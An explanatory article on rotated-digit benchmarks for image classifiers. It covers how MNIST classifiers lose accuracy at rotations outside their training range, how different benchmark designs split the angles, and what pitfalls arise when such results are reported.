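# Rotated-digit benchmarks: measuring how image classifiers fail at orientations they were not trained on

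## Handwritten digits, convolutional classifiers and the idea of a training range

A rotated-digit benchmark tests image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. The experimenter trains a classifier on handwritten digits at some angles, most often upright, then gives it digits at other angles and counts the correct answers. Rotation is useful because the experimenter can vary it gradually, from 10° to 80° away from the nearest training angle, for example, and plot the error against that distance.

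In *Sorted Convolutional Network for Achieving Continuous Rotational Invariance*, Mo and Zhao (2023) trained an ordinary six-layer network on only upright images from MNIST, the standard set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. They then rotated each of MNIST's 10,000 test digits through the full circle in steps of 10°, making 36 versions of the test set, or 360,000 images. The network classified 99.43% of the upright test digits correctly, but its accuracy over all 36 versions was 44.53%, or about 43% excluding the upright version. *ElasticZO* (2025) reports accuracy at individual angles, with 74.41% at 30° and 46.58% at 45°, for a smaller network trained for one pass through the upright digits. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) used the same design with computer-generated digits in place of MNIST, keeping every training digit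 upright and testing at 15° steps up to 90°.

Rotated digits are a small example of distribution shift, in which a system works on data unlike the data it learned from. AI safety researchers care about the general problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda, warned that a system may perform badly under a shift while appearing to perform well. Its examples include a wrong medical diagnosis so confident that nobody passes it to a human, and an agent that overloads a power grid because it has misjudged where power is short. The agenda's goals were for a model to do well often on the new data and to detect when it is doing badly. Accuracy at each angle measures only the first. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems and argues that methods for one can often be used for the other.

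### The MNIST digits

MNIST was created to correct a distribution shift. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had issued two collections of handwritten digits, one from Census Bureau employees, intended for training, and one from high-school students, intended for testing. The students' digits were much harder to read. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that they mixed the two because a sound conclusion should not depend on which collection is used for training and which for testing. The training set has 30,000 digits from each source, the test set has 5,000 from each, and no writer appears in both sets.

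The NIST originals are black-and-white scans of 128×128 pixels. LeCun and his colleagues shrank each digit to fit a 20×20 box, keeping its proportions, and the smoothing during shrinking produced the grey levels. They then placed the digit in a 28×28 frame, with the centre of mass of its ink at the frame's centre. An MNIST image is therefore a grid of 784 numbers from 0 (background) to 255 (full ink). Centring by mass matters a little for rotation, because the box around a lopsided digit can sit off centre.

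In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) rebuilt the lost preprocessing code and found that a rounding error in its last step leaves the centre of mass, on average, half a pixel from the true centre of the frame. Rotating an image about the frame's centre also rotates this offset, so at 180° the average digit is a whole pixel from its position in the training images. Yadav and Bottou also report that a network does substantially worse on the standard test set when trained on images with the half-pixel error corrected, so a rotation test probably includes a slight displacement effect along with the rotation.

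The order of the test file can matter too. LeCun and colleagues describe the first 5,000 test images as cleaner and easier than the rest, but Yadav and Bottou, who traced each digit to its writer, attribute the first 5,001 to high-school students and the remainder to only 48 Census employees. If Yadav and Bottou are right, a test that rotates only the first thousand digits to save time uses a harder sample than the full set.

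People's handwritten digits lean to the right or left, and nobody straightened them for MNIST. Deskewing straightens a digit by finding its main axis and shifting its rows of pixels sideways until that axis is vertical. On the list that LeCun and colleagues keep, this cuts the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a digit with stored examples, from 5.0% to 2.4%, and the error of a small non-convolutional neural network from 4.7% to 1.6%. A lean is a shear and not a rotation, but the two look alike when they are slight. *Pruning Distorted Images in MNIST Handwritten Digits* (2023) lists unrotated test digits that its network misread because their writers had set them at an angle. So "0°" in these experiments means the angle at which people happened to write, which varies narrowly around the vertical.

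### What a convolutional classifier computes

Most of the classifiers in these tests are convolutional neural networks. Their basic part is a filter, a small square of numbers called weights. The network lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. For a filter $W$ over the pixel $X_0$ of an image $F$, the result is

$$\Phi(X_0) = \sum_{P} W(P)\, F(X_0 + P),$$

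where $P$ runs over the positions in the filter. The filter then slides along by one pixel and the sum begins again, until every position has a value. Take a 3×3 filter with 2 in each cell of the middle column and −1 in the cells on either side. Over an upright stroke one pixel wide, with ink counted as 1, it gives 6; over a level stroke through its middle row it gives 0. The values together form a new image, a feature map, which in this case shows where the digit has upright strokes. Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training starts from arbitrary ones and adjusts them in small steps so that the correct label becomes more probable on the training images.

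Pooling between some of the layers shrinks the maps. In 2×2 max-pooling, the network keeps only the largest of every four neighbouring values, so the exact position of a stroke matters less. Later filters process the maps that earlier ones produced and cover larger parts of the digit.

Mo and Zhao's network shows the whole sequence. It has six layers of filters, which produce 32 maps at first and 128 at the end. Two pooling steps reduce each map from 28×28 to 14×14 and then to 7×7, and a final averaging leaves one number per map. The last layer combines those 128 numbers into ten scores, one for each digit. The usual way to turn scores $s_0, \dots, s_9$ into probabilities is the softmax function,

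$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},$$

which makes them all positive and makes them add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the digit with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

Networks far smaller than today's can classify handwritten digits well. LeNet-5, a 1990s design still used in rotation tests, has an error rate of 0.95% in the results listed by LeCun and colleagues. In *InstantFT*, Sugiura and Matsutani (2025) trained a similar network with 61,706 adjustable numbers, 850 of them in the last layer. They rotated test digits in steps of 15° up to 90°, and the network's accuracy dropped sharply at the larger angles. They used these angles as a stand-in for changes that a small device might encounter after installation. Convolution applies the same filter at every position, so when a stroke moves sideways, the filter's response moves with it. This property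 is called equivariance, and ordinary convolution lacks it for rotation.

### How a program turns an image

A program that rotates an image works backwards from the result. For each pixel of the new image it asks which point of the old image lands there. Measure positions from the centre of the frame, with $x$ to the right and $y$ upwards. If the digit turns anticlockwise by an angle $\theta$, the new pixel at $(x, y)$ takes its value from the old point

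$$(x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta,\; -x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta),$$

which is the position $(x, y)$ turned back by $\theta$. Going backwards guarantees that every new pixel gets a value; a program that pushed old pixels forward would leave holes. Where the old point lies outside the frame, the program normally fills in background.

Each pixel in the rotated image takes its value from a point in the original image, and that point seldom coincides with a pixel. The frame is 28 pixels wide, so its centre lies between pixels, and pixel coordinates measured from the centre are half-integers such as 0.5 and 1.5. For a turn of 45°, the new pixel at (6.5, 0.5) comes from roughly (4.95, −4.24). Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four pixels around that point, giving more weight to the nearer ones. Here the weights are 41% for the pixel at (4.5, −4.5), 33% for its right-hand neighbour,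 and 14% and 12% for the two above. *Rotation-Robust Regression with Convolutional Model Trees* (2026) used this method to turn the full MNIST test set to seven angles between −60° and 60°.

Averaging softens the strokes. LeCun and his colleagues also resampled the training images when they shrank them, but Yadav and Bottou discovered that the shrinking code measured the exact overlap between old and new pixels and did not interpolate in this way. A rotated test digit has therefore gone through one more round of smoothing than any training digit, and that alone could in principle lower a classifier's accuracy. Rotations by multiples of 90° avoid this extra smoothing. At 90° the formula gives $(y, -x)$, which is always the position of another pixel, so the program only rearranges the values, and interpolation can't cause any loss of accuracy.

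Cropping removes little of a rotated digit. The corner of a 20×20 box is $10\sqrt{2}$, or about 14.1, pixels from the middle of the box, and the frame extends 14 pixels from its centre to each side. A digit with ink in the corner of its box would therefore lose about a tenth of a pixel when turned by 45°. Most digits are taller than they are wide and stay well inside the frame. For example, a digit 20 pixels high and 14 wide reaches at most 12.2 pixels from the middle of its box. A lopsided digit whose box sits off centre may lose slightly more.

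### Training range, accuracy curve and covariate shift

The training range is the set of rotation angles that occur in the training images, and an out-of-range angle is a test angle outside it. For Mo and Zhao's network, the training range is nominally only 0°. But handwriting naturally leans, so the range has no sharp edge, and a test at 5° may be barely outside it. An experimenter can also widen the range on purpose. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Deep Architectures*, Larochelle, Erhan and colleagues (2007) widened it to the full circle when they built mnist-rot, which leaves no test angle out of range.

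The accuracy curve plots test accuracy against the rotation angle. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) gives a coarse one for a standard convolutional network, with the angle random within each band: 80.80% for turns of 0° to 60°, 23.89% for 60° to 120°, and 37.53% for 120° to 180°. The curve can evidently rise again after falling. Its natural floor is the chance level, which is 10% for guessing among ten equally frequent digits. In *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), networks trained only on upright digits still classified about 40% of rotated ones correctly, a drop of about 55 points but four times the chance level.

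The precision of each point on such a curve depends on how many digits were used to measure it. By the standard formula that Yadav and Bottou apply to MNIST, an accuracy of 50% measured on 10,000 digits has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. With the 1,024 digits that Sugiura and Matsutani sampled, the margin is about three points. Sampling error of this size could not explain a drop of 50 points, but it may explain a two-point gap between neighbouring angles.

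Rotation is usually classed as a covariate shift, a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the correct label for a given input does not. Formally, $p_0(y|x) = p^*(y|x)$, where $x$ is the image, $y$ is its label, $p_0$ is the distribution of the training data and $p^*$ is that of the data in use. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) use the term more loosely in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, for altered inputs whose true label is still one of the training classes. Their first illustration is a LeNet tested on increasingly rotated MNIST digits. They distinguish such inputs from those for which no available label is right, such as pictures from a different dataset.

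Rotation fits the strict definition of covariate shift well enough for small turns but can fail it for larger ones. A 6 turned by 180° can be the same image as an upright 9, so that image has two correct labels, depending on which digit it came from. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* objects to the covariate shift assumption in general because it is very strong and cannot be tested in deployment, where the labels needed to check it are missing. A rotation test avoids the second problem because the experimenter rotated the digits and knows their labels.

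The same paper describes a standard correction for covariate shift, which weights each training example by $p^*(x)/p_0(x)$ so that examples typical of the new data count for more. The correction works poorly unless the two distributions are close, because otherwise a few examples receive enormous weights. An out-of-range angle is the extreme case. Upright training data contain almost no images that look like a 4 on its side, so $p_0(x)$ is practically zero for such images, and reweighting cannot supply the missing examples.

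## Dividing the angles between training and test

Training only on upright digits leaves almost the whole circle without examples. Other benchmarks divide the angles differently, even when their names are similar or identical. *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training* (2023), a paper on classifiers for shifted data, uses both a "Rotated MNIST" and a "Rotating MNIST". Its Rotated MNIST has digits at six fixed angles from 0° to 75°. Its Rotating MNIST has digits at angles all round the circle, but only those below 45° have labels. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) also uses the name "Rotated MNIST", but its digits can be at any angle from 0° to 60°. An accuracy on "rotated MNIST" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which angles the training images covered.

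| Design | Labelled training angles | Test angles | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| mnist-rot | The full circle | The full circle | How well can a method learn digits at every angle from examples at every angle? |
| Upright training with a sweep | 0° | Regular steps away from 0°, sometimes round the full circle | How fast does accuracy fall as digits turn away from upright? |
| Limited band | A range, such as 0° to 45° | Angles beyond the range | How far does learning from a range of angles carry past its edge? |
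| RotatedMNIST | Five of 0°, 15°, 30°, 45°, 60° and 75° | The sixth | Does learning from several angles carry over to a new one 15° away? |
| Gradual rotation | At or near 0°, with unlabelled digits at angles up to 60° | About 60° | Can a classifier follow a slow turn without new labels? |

Another design withholds an angle from only one digit class to test whether a network can learn that angle from the other classes.

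### mnist-rot has no shift in angle

Larochelle and colleagues rotated each digit in mnist-rot by a random angle drawn from the full circle. They used 10,000 digits for training, 2,000 for validation (choosing settings such as network size) and 50,000 for testing.

Larochelle and colleagues created the dataset to compare networks of several layers with simpler classifiers on harder problems, not to test a shift in angle. By 2007, researchers had made such comparisons mainly on plain MNIST, where many methods do well. Larochelle and colleagues wanted problems in which several properties of an image vary at once, including rotation. Their companion datasets put the digits on random noise or on patches of photographs, and one combines photographs with rotation.

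A support vector machine, which classifies an image by comparing it with selected training examples, had the lowest error rate on mnist-rot, at 10.38%. Two networks with three hidden layers had error rates of 11.43% and 12.30%, and an ordinary network with one hidden layer had 17.62%. On the same number of unrotated digits, the support vector machine's error rate was 3.03% and the ordinary network's was 4.69%. Rotation more than tripled both models' error rates, even though the training set covered every test angle.

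Part of the reason must be that the examples are spread more thinly. Ten thousand images spread over 360 degrees and ten classes leave fewer than three per class per degree. Larochelle and colleagues nevertheless thought the support vector machine did so well because the training set was large enough, given that rotation was the only variation added to that of ordinary handwriting. When they combined rotation with photographic backgrounds, the support vector machine's error rate rose to 32.62%, compared with 24.09% for the better of the two deeper networks. Later networks have far lower error rates on mnist-rot, but they too were tested on angles that the training set contains.

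### Upright digits or a limited band in training

Mo and Zhao's experiment is a typical sweep. They train on upright digits and test on digits rotated in steps of 10° around the circle, which gives an accuracy at each distance from the training range, from zero up to 180°. Many papers use a shorter sweep to study domain adaptation, in which a method also receives unlabelled images from the test condition. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) takes the six-angle RotatedMNIST dataset, with 11,666 digits at each angle, and uses only the upright digits as labelled training data. The other five angles serve as separate tests, at distances of 15° to 75°.

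A classifier's score depends on the spread of the test angles as well as their distance from the training angles. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in the Absence of Source Data* (2020) varied the two separately for a classifier trained on the standard MNIST training set. It limited the central test angle to 60° in either direction, because larger rotations can change a digit's correct label. The unadapted classifier's accuracy fell drastically as the range of test angles widened. Still, a test set spread evenly from −60° to 60° contains many nearly upright digits, unlike one fixed at 60°, so the same classifier can score very differently on the two even though both "go up to 60°".

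Training on a limited band of angles gives the classifier some experience of rotation before the test. In *Continuously Indexed Domain Adaptation*, Wang and colleagues (2020) provided labels only for digits rotated by 0° to 45° and supplied digits at the remaining angles without labels. Two standard adaptation methods, ADDA and DANN, which try to make a network's internal features look alike for labelled and unlabelled images, hardly improved on a classifier with no adaptation and sometimes did worse. A third, CUA, did fairly well close to the labelled band and poorly far from it. The paper's own methods, which treat the angle as a continuous quantity, adapted successfully.

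Distance from the training angles has to be measured around the circle. Some of the methods in this comparison needed separate groups of images, so Wang and colleagues divided the unlabelled digits into seven 45° bands, from 45°–90° up to 315°–360°. The last band is as close to the labelled band (0°–45°) as the first, because 360° is the same angle as 0°. A digit at 350° is only 10° out of range. The most distant angle is 202.5°, which is 157.5° from either edge of the labelled band. An accuracy curve for this design should therefore plot accuracy against distance to the nearest training angle, or at least mark both edges of the labelled band.

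### Gradual rotation

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) asked whether a classifier can adapt to gradual change without new labels. They rotated MNIST's training digits by angles between 0° and 60° and kept labels only for digits rotated by less than 5°. They tested the classifier on digits rotated by 55° to 60°.

Gradual self-training starts with a classifier trained on the labelled digits. This classifier labels unlabelled digits at slightly larger angles, and a new round of training treats those labels as correct. The process repeats until it reaches the last angles. If each step is small, most of the assigned labels are right. If the first classifier labelled digits at 60° directly, far more of the labels would be wrong.

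Gradual self-training reached 87.9% accuracy on the final angles, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.2 points either way over five runs. It did better than self-training directly on the final angles or on all the unlabelled digits at once, so the order of the angles helped. Each digit appeared at only one angle, so the method could not carry a label from one angle to the next by following the same image.

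Researchers also have to choose how finely to divide the rotation. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* started from 5,000 upright labelled digits and 42,000 unlabelled ones rotated between 0° and 60°, then varied the number of steps and the number of digits in each step. *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Manifold-Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) used steps of 15°, with 4,200 different digits at each angle. Its method did 8 percentage points better than gradual self-training at 60°, the last angle.

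These accuracies are not comparable with those from an upright sweep. The unlabelled training images include the final angles, so 60° is inside the training range and only its labels are missing. A good result at 60° shows that a classifier can adapt if someone collects images as the angle changes, but not how well a fixed classifier would do there.

### RotatedMNIST and the two end angles

RotatedMNIST is a benchmark for domain generalisation, in which a method learns from several labelled sources of data and receives no data from the test source. In *Domain Generalization for Object Recognition with Multi-task Autoencoders*, Ghifary, Kleijn and colleagues (2015) took 1,000 MNIST training digits, 100 from each class, and shrank them to 16×16 pixels. They copied the whole set at each of six angles, from 0° to 75° anticlockwise, then trained on five angles and tested on the sixth. Testing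 on each angle in turn gives six accuracies, which papers usually average.

The average over the six held-out angles combines tests of interpolation and extrapolation. Four of the angles test interpolation, because the training set has digits 15° away on both sides. For example, a classifier tested on 30° has trained on digits at 15° and 45°. The other two angles, 0° and 75°, test extrapolation, but each is only 15° outside the training range.

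*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) provides the clearest measurements. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released DomainBed with it, a common set of code, datasets and rules for comparing methods, because published results had used different networks, amounts of data and ways of choosing settings. For the rotated digits, they divided all of MNIST evenly among the six angles and used a small convolutional network. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and held-out angle, and repeated the whole study three times.

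Their baseline was ordinary training, which minimises the error over all the training images and ignores each image's angle. Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Moment Alignment* using the DomainBed code, but with only five combinations of settings instead of 20. The table compares both results with those of two earlier methods: the best method of Ghifary and colleagues, and DIVA, a 2019 method by Ilse and colleagues that had the highest average before DomainBed. All figures are percentages of correct answers at the held-out angle.

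| Result | 0° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghifary and colleagues, best method | 82.5 | 96.3 | 93.4 | 78.6 | 94.2 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| DIVA, as listed by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz | 93.5 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 93.0 | 97.2 |
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, ordinary training | 95.6 | 99.0 | 98.9 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 98.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, ordinary training | 95.3 | 98.6 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.1 | 97.8 |

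In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results, the error is about 1% at each of the four inner angles but 4.4% at 0° and 3.3% at 75°, even though every held-out angle is 15° from its nearest training angle. The average accuracy is 98.0%, and the two end angles account for two thirds of the error. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern, with errors of 4.7% and 3.9% at the end angles and between 0.9% and 1.4% elsewhere.

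The natural lean of handwriting probably helps classifiers at the inner angles. Some digits in the 15° set lean enough to look like digits at 30°, and so do some in the 45° set that lean the other way. When 0° is held out, this help comes from one side only. The 0° test images may also be slightly sharper than any in the training set, because unrotated images need no interpolation between pixels. This sharpness could be one reason 0° is harder than 75° in both runs.

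The average also doesn't show that ordinary training beat DIVA only at the two end angles, by 2.1 points at 0° and 3.7 points at 75°. DIVA was more accurate at all four inner angles, by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that ordinary training did so well partly because they used the full dataset, while earlier work had used 1,000 digits.

Papers that compared their scores directly had already used different amounts of data. *Best sources forward* (2018) used 1,000 digits per class, ten times as many as Ghifary and colleagues, and compared its results with theirs. Its average was 92.0%, and some of the gain of more than four points may have come from the extra digits. In the 2015 results, all seven methods did worse at 45° than at any other inner angle, although nothing about the position of 45° sets it apart from 30° or 60°. The dip is absent from *Best sources forward* and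 from the DomainBed results, so it may have been a peculiarity of the small set of original images.

### Differences between methods

DomainBed compared ordinary training with eight methods designed to cope with new conditions. With settings chosen on the training angles, all nine averaged between 97.9% and 98.1% accuracy, with standard errors of up to 0.1 points, so the differences are too small to rank the methods meaningfully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested each network on about 9,300 digits, 80% of those at the held-out angle, so a tenth of a point at one angle is about nine digits.

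A gap at a single angle can look more convincing and still reverse in another comparison. With settings chosen on the training angles, MMD, a method that penalises differences between a network's internal features at different angles, scored 96.6% at 0° and ordinary training scored 95.6%, both with standard errors of 0.1 points. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose the settings on the test angle instead, MMD scored 95.7% and ordinary training 96.0%. Ordinary training is also ahead, by 0.3 points, in a later table in *Fishr* (Ramé, Dancette and Cord, 2022), where settings were again chosen on the training angles. A standard error estimated from three repetitions is itself very uncertain, and with nine methods and six angles, a few large gaps will appear by luck.

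Ramé and colleagues list 18 methods with average accuracies from 97.4% to 98.2%, including 98.0% for ordinary training. ARM has the highest average, but its lead over ordinary training shrinks from 0.8 points when 0° is held out to 0.1 when 75° is. Every method with separate figures for each angle is less accurate when the held-out angle is 0° or 75° than when it is any of the four angles between them, under either way of choosing settings. Chen and colleagues likewise found averages of 97.8% to 98.0% for the four methods in their main comparison, including their own. The position of the held-out angle thus affects accuracy much more than the choice among these methods, and a benchmark that reports only the average doesn't show this.

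The high scores on RotatedMNIST are weak evidence of accuracy at larger rotations, because every test angle is less than 30° outside the training range. In *ElasticZO*, a network trained on upright digits already got about a quarter of the digits wrong at 30°. The 98% accuracy on RotatedMNIST could therefore fall steeply a little further outside the range.

### Reused digits, chosen settings and rotated copies

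Ghifary and colleagues used the same 1,000 digits at every angle because their method trained a network to take a digit at one angle and reconstruct it at the others, which required matching images. In a classification test, this reuse leaks information about the test digits into training. When 30° is the test angle, every test digit is also in the training set at 15° and 45°, with its label. A classifier could get an oddly written 4 right by memorising that particular 4, and its accuracy would then overstate how well it handles new digits at 30°.

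Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore gave each digit only one angle, as Kumar and colleagues had done. The leak should help most at the inner angles, where a test digit has close copies on both sides. If Ilse and colleagues followed the usual practice of reusing digits, the leak could explain DIVA's small lead at those angles. DomainBed's division still allows a milder overlap, because one writer's digits can appear at both training and test angles. A sweep that trains on MNIST's training digits and rotates only its test digits avoids both problems, because the two sets have no writers in common.

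A paper also has to say how its experimenters chose among the networks they trained. Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, and different settings give different accuracies at the held-out angle. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways to choose:

- Keep back some digits at the five training angles and take the network that does best on them.
- Hold out each training angle in turn, average the results, and retrain on all five angles with the best settings.
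- Take the network that does best on a separate sample of digits at the test angle itself.

The choice among these three rules made almost no difference to ordinary training, which averaged 98.0%, 98.0% and 98.1%. For DANN, one of the methods that had failed to help in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the averages were 97.9%, 89.1% (with a standard error of 5.5 points) and 97.9%. At 15°, the second rule gave DANN 78.1%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, so at least one of the three repetitions must have had very low accuracy. A reader who saw only the 89.1% would conclude that DANN handles rotation poorly, when most of its gap from ordinary training comes from how the experimenters picked the settings.

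Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not accept the third rule as valid benchmarking, because it uses labelled digits from the angle that is supposed to be new. They report its results only for reference and allow each method 20 attempts. Chen and colleagues defend the rule. They argue that few people would deploy a model without checking it on at least some data from its new setting, and that nobody should expect a network chosen on the training distribution to do well on a different one. This is a fair description of careful deployment, but measuring what happens at an angle nobody prepared for requires choosing the network without data from that angle. For ordinary training, the choice between the first and third rules makes little practical difference, since Chen and colleagues obtained 97.8% under both.

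The last precaution is to avoid augmenting the training set with rotated copies of its images. Suppose 0° is the held-out angle and the experimenter adds copies of the training digits turned at random by up to 15° either way. Some digits from the 15° set then end up at or near 0°, and the test no longer requires extrapolation. Larger random turns would bring the whole circle into training and make the experiment resemble mnist-rot. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz rule out rotated copies for RotatedMNIST, where the experimenter knows in advance exactly what will change, and they use no augmentation on it at all. They use crops, flips and colour changes on DomainBed's photographic datasets, because the differences between those datasets arose naturally and a practitioner could reasonably try the same thing. The restriction applies to experiments that use rotation to stand in for an unforeseen change,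 and someone who just needs a classifier for rotated digits has no reason to avoid rotated training copies.

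## How accuracy falls with the angle, and how much of the fall is the classifier's

When an ordinary classifier has trained only on upright digits, its accuracy falls fastest between about 30° and 60°, is lowest around 90° and partly recovers towards 180°. Karella, Šroubek and colleagues (2023), in *H-NeXt*, list figures from an earlier paper for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, after training on upright MNIST digits:

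| Test angle | 0° | 30° | 120° | 150° | 210° | 240° | 300° | 330° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 99.5 | 91.9 | 29.7 | 48.8 | 51.1 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 90.0 |

This network's accuracy falls 8 to 10 points at 30° and 330°, which are both 30° from upright. It falls another 55 points between 330° and 300°. At 150° and 210°, both 30° from upside down, it recovers to about 50%.

The same list gives ResNet-50 an overall accuracy of 42.4%, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The test used twelve angles, 30° apart. To match that average, accuracy at the four angles missing from the list (60°, 90°, 180° and 270°) would have to average about 7%, yet the network gets about half the digits right at the angles on either side of 180°. The overall figure may come from a different set of angles.

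Another ResNet-50 produced the same shape in *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023). This is the experiment with 60° bands that *Epistemic Deep Learning* also reports, here with all six bands:

| Band of test angles | −180° to −120° | −120° to −60° | −60° to 0° | 0° to 60° | 60° to 120° | 120° to 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 36.4 | 21.9 | 74.4 | 80.8 | 23.9 | 37.5 |

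Three other kinds of network in the comparison, all designed to estimate their own uncertainty, had nearly the same curve. Their accuracy was between 19% and 26% in the two bands around 90° and between 36% and 39% in the two bands nearest 180°. All four networks were also 3 to 7 points more accurate from 0° to 60° than from −60° to 0°. Most digits are not mirror images of themselves, so turning them left or right produces different shapes, and an accuracy curve need not be symmetrical.

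The recovery near 180° may be slightly too large in this experiment because the training settings include horizontal flips. An upside-down 3 looks much like a mirrored 3, so a network trained on mirrored digits has in effect already been trained on upside-down 3s.

The decline can start earlier than it does for ResNet-50. The small convolutional network in *ElasticZO* got about a quarter of the digits wrong at 30°, and both networks in *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* did worse still. These were vision transformers, which cut an image into square patches and compare the patches with one another. The comparison ignores where each patch lies, so the network needs a separate code for position. One network learned a code for each place in the image, and the other derived its codes from similarities between patches. The experimenters trained both on 50,000 upright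 digits in a computer font and tested them on 10,000 digits at each angle:

| Accuracy (%) at | 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-based positions | 86.2 | 56.9 | 31.5 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 18.7 |
| Learned positions | 66.3 | 34.4 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 7.9 | 3.0 |

The font may partly explain the early fall. Printed digits don't lean, so the training range is a single angle, while handwriting leans naturally, so an MNIST classifier's training data already includes some small rotations. Training on several angles adds more, as in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's tests, where accuracy 15° outside the training range was still above 95%. But the networks differ as well as the digits, and the two effects can't be separated using these results.

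The 3.0% accuracy at 90° is well below chance, so chance is not a lower limit. A network does worse than guessing if it consistently reads one digit as another, and in a single font every 4 on its side looks much like every other 4. The 3.0% deserves some caution, though, because the paper's text describes 18.7% as nearly double the other network's accuracy at 90°, when it is about six times 3.0%.

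### Upright and rotated training compared

A low score on rotated digits could mean that the network is too small or too simple to handle them. Facundo Quiroga and three colleagues tested this in *Revisiting Data Augmentation for Rotational Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each of two small convolutional networks, they trained one copy on upright digits and another on digits rotated by random angles from the full circle, then tested both copies on both kinds of digit. One network had five convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from all the units in the previous layer. The other used only convolutions and a final averaging step.

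The copies trained on upright digits lost about 55 points when the test digits were rotated, falling to roughly 40%. The copies trained on rotated digits lost only 1 to 2 points on upright digits and classified rotated digits nearly as well as an ordinary network classifies upright ones. The figures for upright training are rounded, and a drop of 55 points from the usual 99% would leave 44%, close to Mo and Zhao's 44.53% and to the 45.86% in *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* for angles drawn from the full circle.

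Quiroga and colleagues found the 1-to-2-point drop in accuracy surprisingly small, because both copies had the same number of adjustable weights and one had to learn every digit at every angle. They suggest that the upright copy may contain redundant filters. They used accuracy on the test set to decide when to stop training, which probably raised all the scores a little, but not by enough to affect a gap of 55 points.

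They repeated the comparison with two designs intended to cope with rotation. One adds a module that learns to turn the image before the rest of the network classifies it. With upright training, accuracy on rotated digits still collapsed, because the module also needs rotated examples to learn from. The other design applies each filter in four orientations. One version scored about 10 points higher on rotated digits than the other upright-trained networks, but another showed no such gain.

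### What an average over the circle conceals

Several of these experiments reduce the whole curve to one number between 40% and 46%, and very different curves can have the same average. Suppose a classifier gets 98% of digits right within 60° of upright, which is a third of the circle, and 11% right everywhere else. Its average is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 98\% + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 11\% = 40\%.$$

A classifier with 40% accuracy at every angle can have the same average accuracy as one that does well near upright and badly at large angles. The second classifier would work well on forms scanned slightly crooked and be nearly useless on forms scanned sideways, while the first would be poor at both.

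Measured curves are closer to the first case, although accuracy already drops well before 60°. The average also depends on the range of angles tested. The bands in *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* give the same ResNet-50 an average accuracy of 78% for turns of up to 60° in either direction, 50% for turns of up to 120° and 46% for the full circle.

Which of two networks is more accurate can also depend on the angle. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* also tested its two designs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. The network with similarity-based positions was 6 to 8 points ahead at 5°, 10° and 15°, but 9 points behind at 30° (23.8% against 32.8%). Its average over the four angles was 3 points higher, so choosing by the average would give the worse network for images rotated by 30°.

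Reporting accuracy at each angle avoids these problems and requires no extra tests. If there is room for only two numbers, the lowest accuracy and the angle where it occurs describe the curve better than the average does.

### Which digits survive and which are misread

Accuracy falls differently for different digits. A 0 looks much the same at every angle, and a 1 or an 8 looks much the same after a half-turn. Quiroga and colleagues give this as one reason why networks trained on upright digits stay so far above chance. The other is that some learned features must happen to respond alike to upright and rotated strokes.

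The symmetrical digits 0, 1 and 8 make up about three tenths of MNIST, so a network that read only these correctly upside down would score about 30% at 180°. ResNet-50 scored 36% to 38% in the bands nearest 180° and about 50% at 150° and 210°, so it must have read some other digits correctly too. The 2 and 5 are likely candidates because, when written with smooth curves, they roughly repeat their shapes after a half-turn. At 90° only the 0 keeps its shape. It can account for about 10 points of the 22% to 24% scored in the middle bands, and the rest must come from other digits.

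Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026), in *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, offer some evidence on symmetry from a different kind of experiment. They trained one model to estimate the angle of a digit as a spread of possible angles, and used another to generate digits. They then searched for digits whose estimated angles matched a chosen pattern, with 15 searches for each pattern:

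- When every angle had to be equally likely, ten of the eleven results that a separate classifier could identify were 0s.
- When two opposite angles had to be equally likely, the results were mostly 8s, 0s, 1s and 6s, with one 5 and one 9.
- When the angle had to be close to upright, nearly all the results were 2s, 3s and 7s.

The samples are small, but the order of the digits agrees with what their shapes suggest. It is also evidence against including the 2 among the digits that stay recognisable when rotated, since a handwritten 2 apparently has a recognisable right way up.

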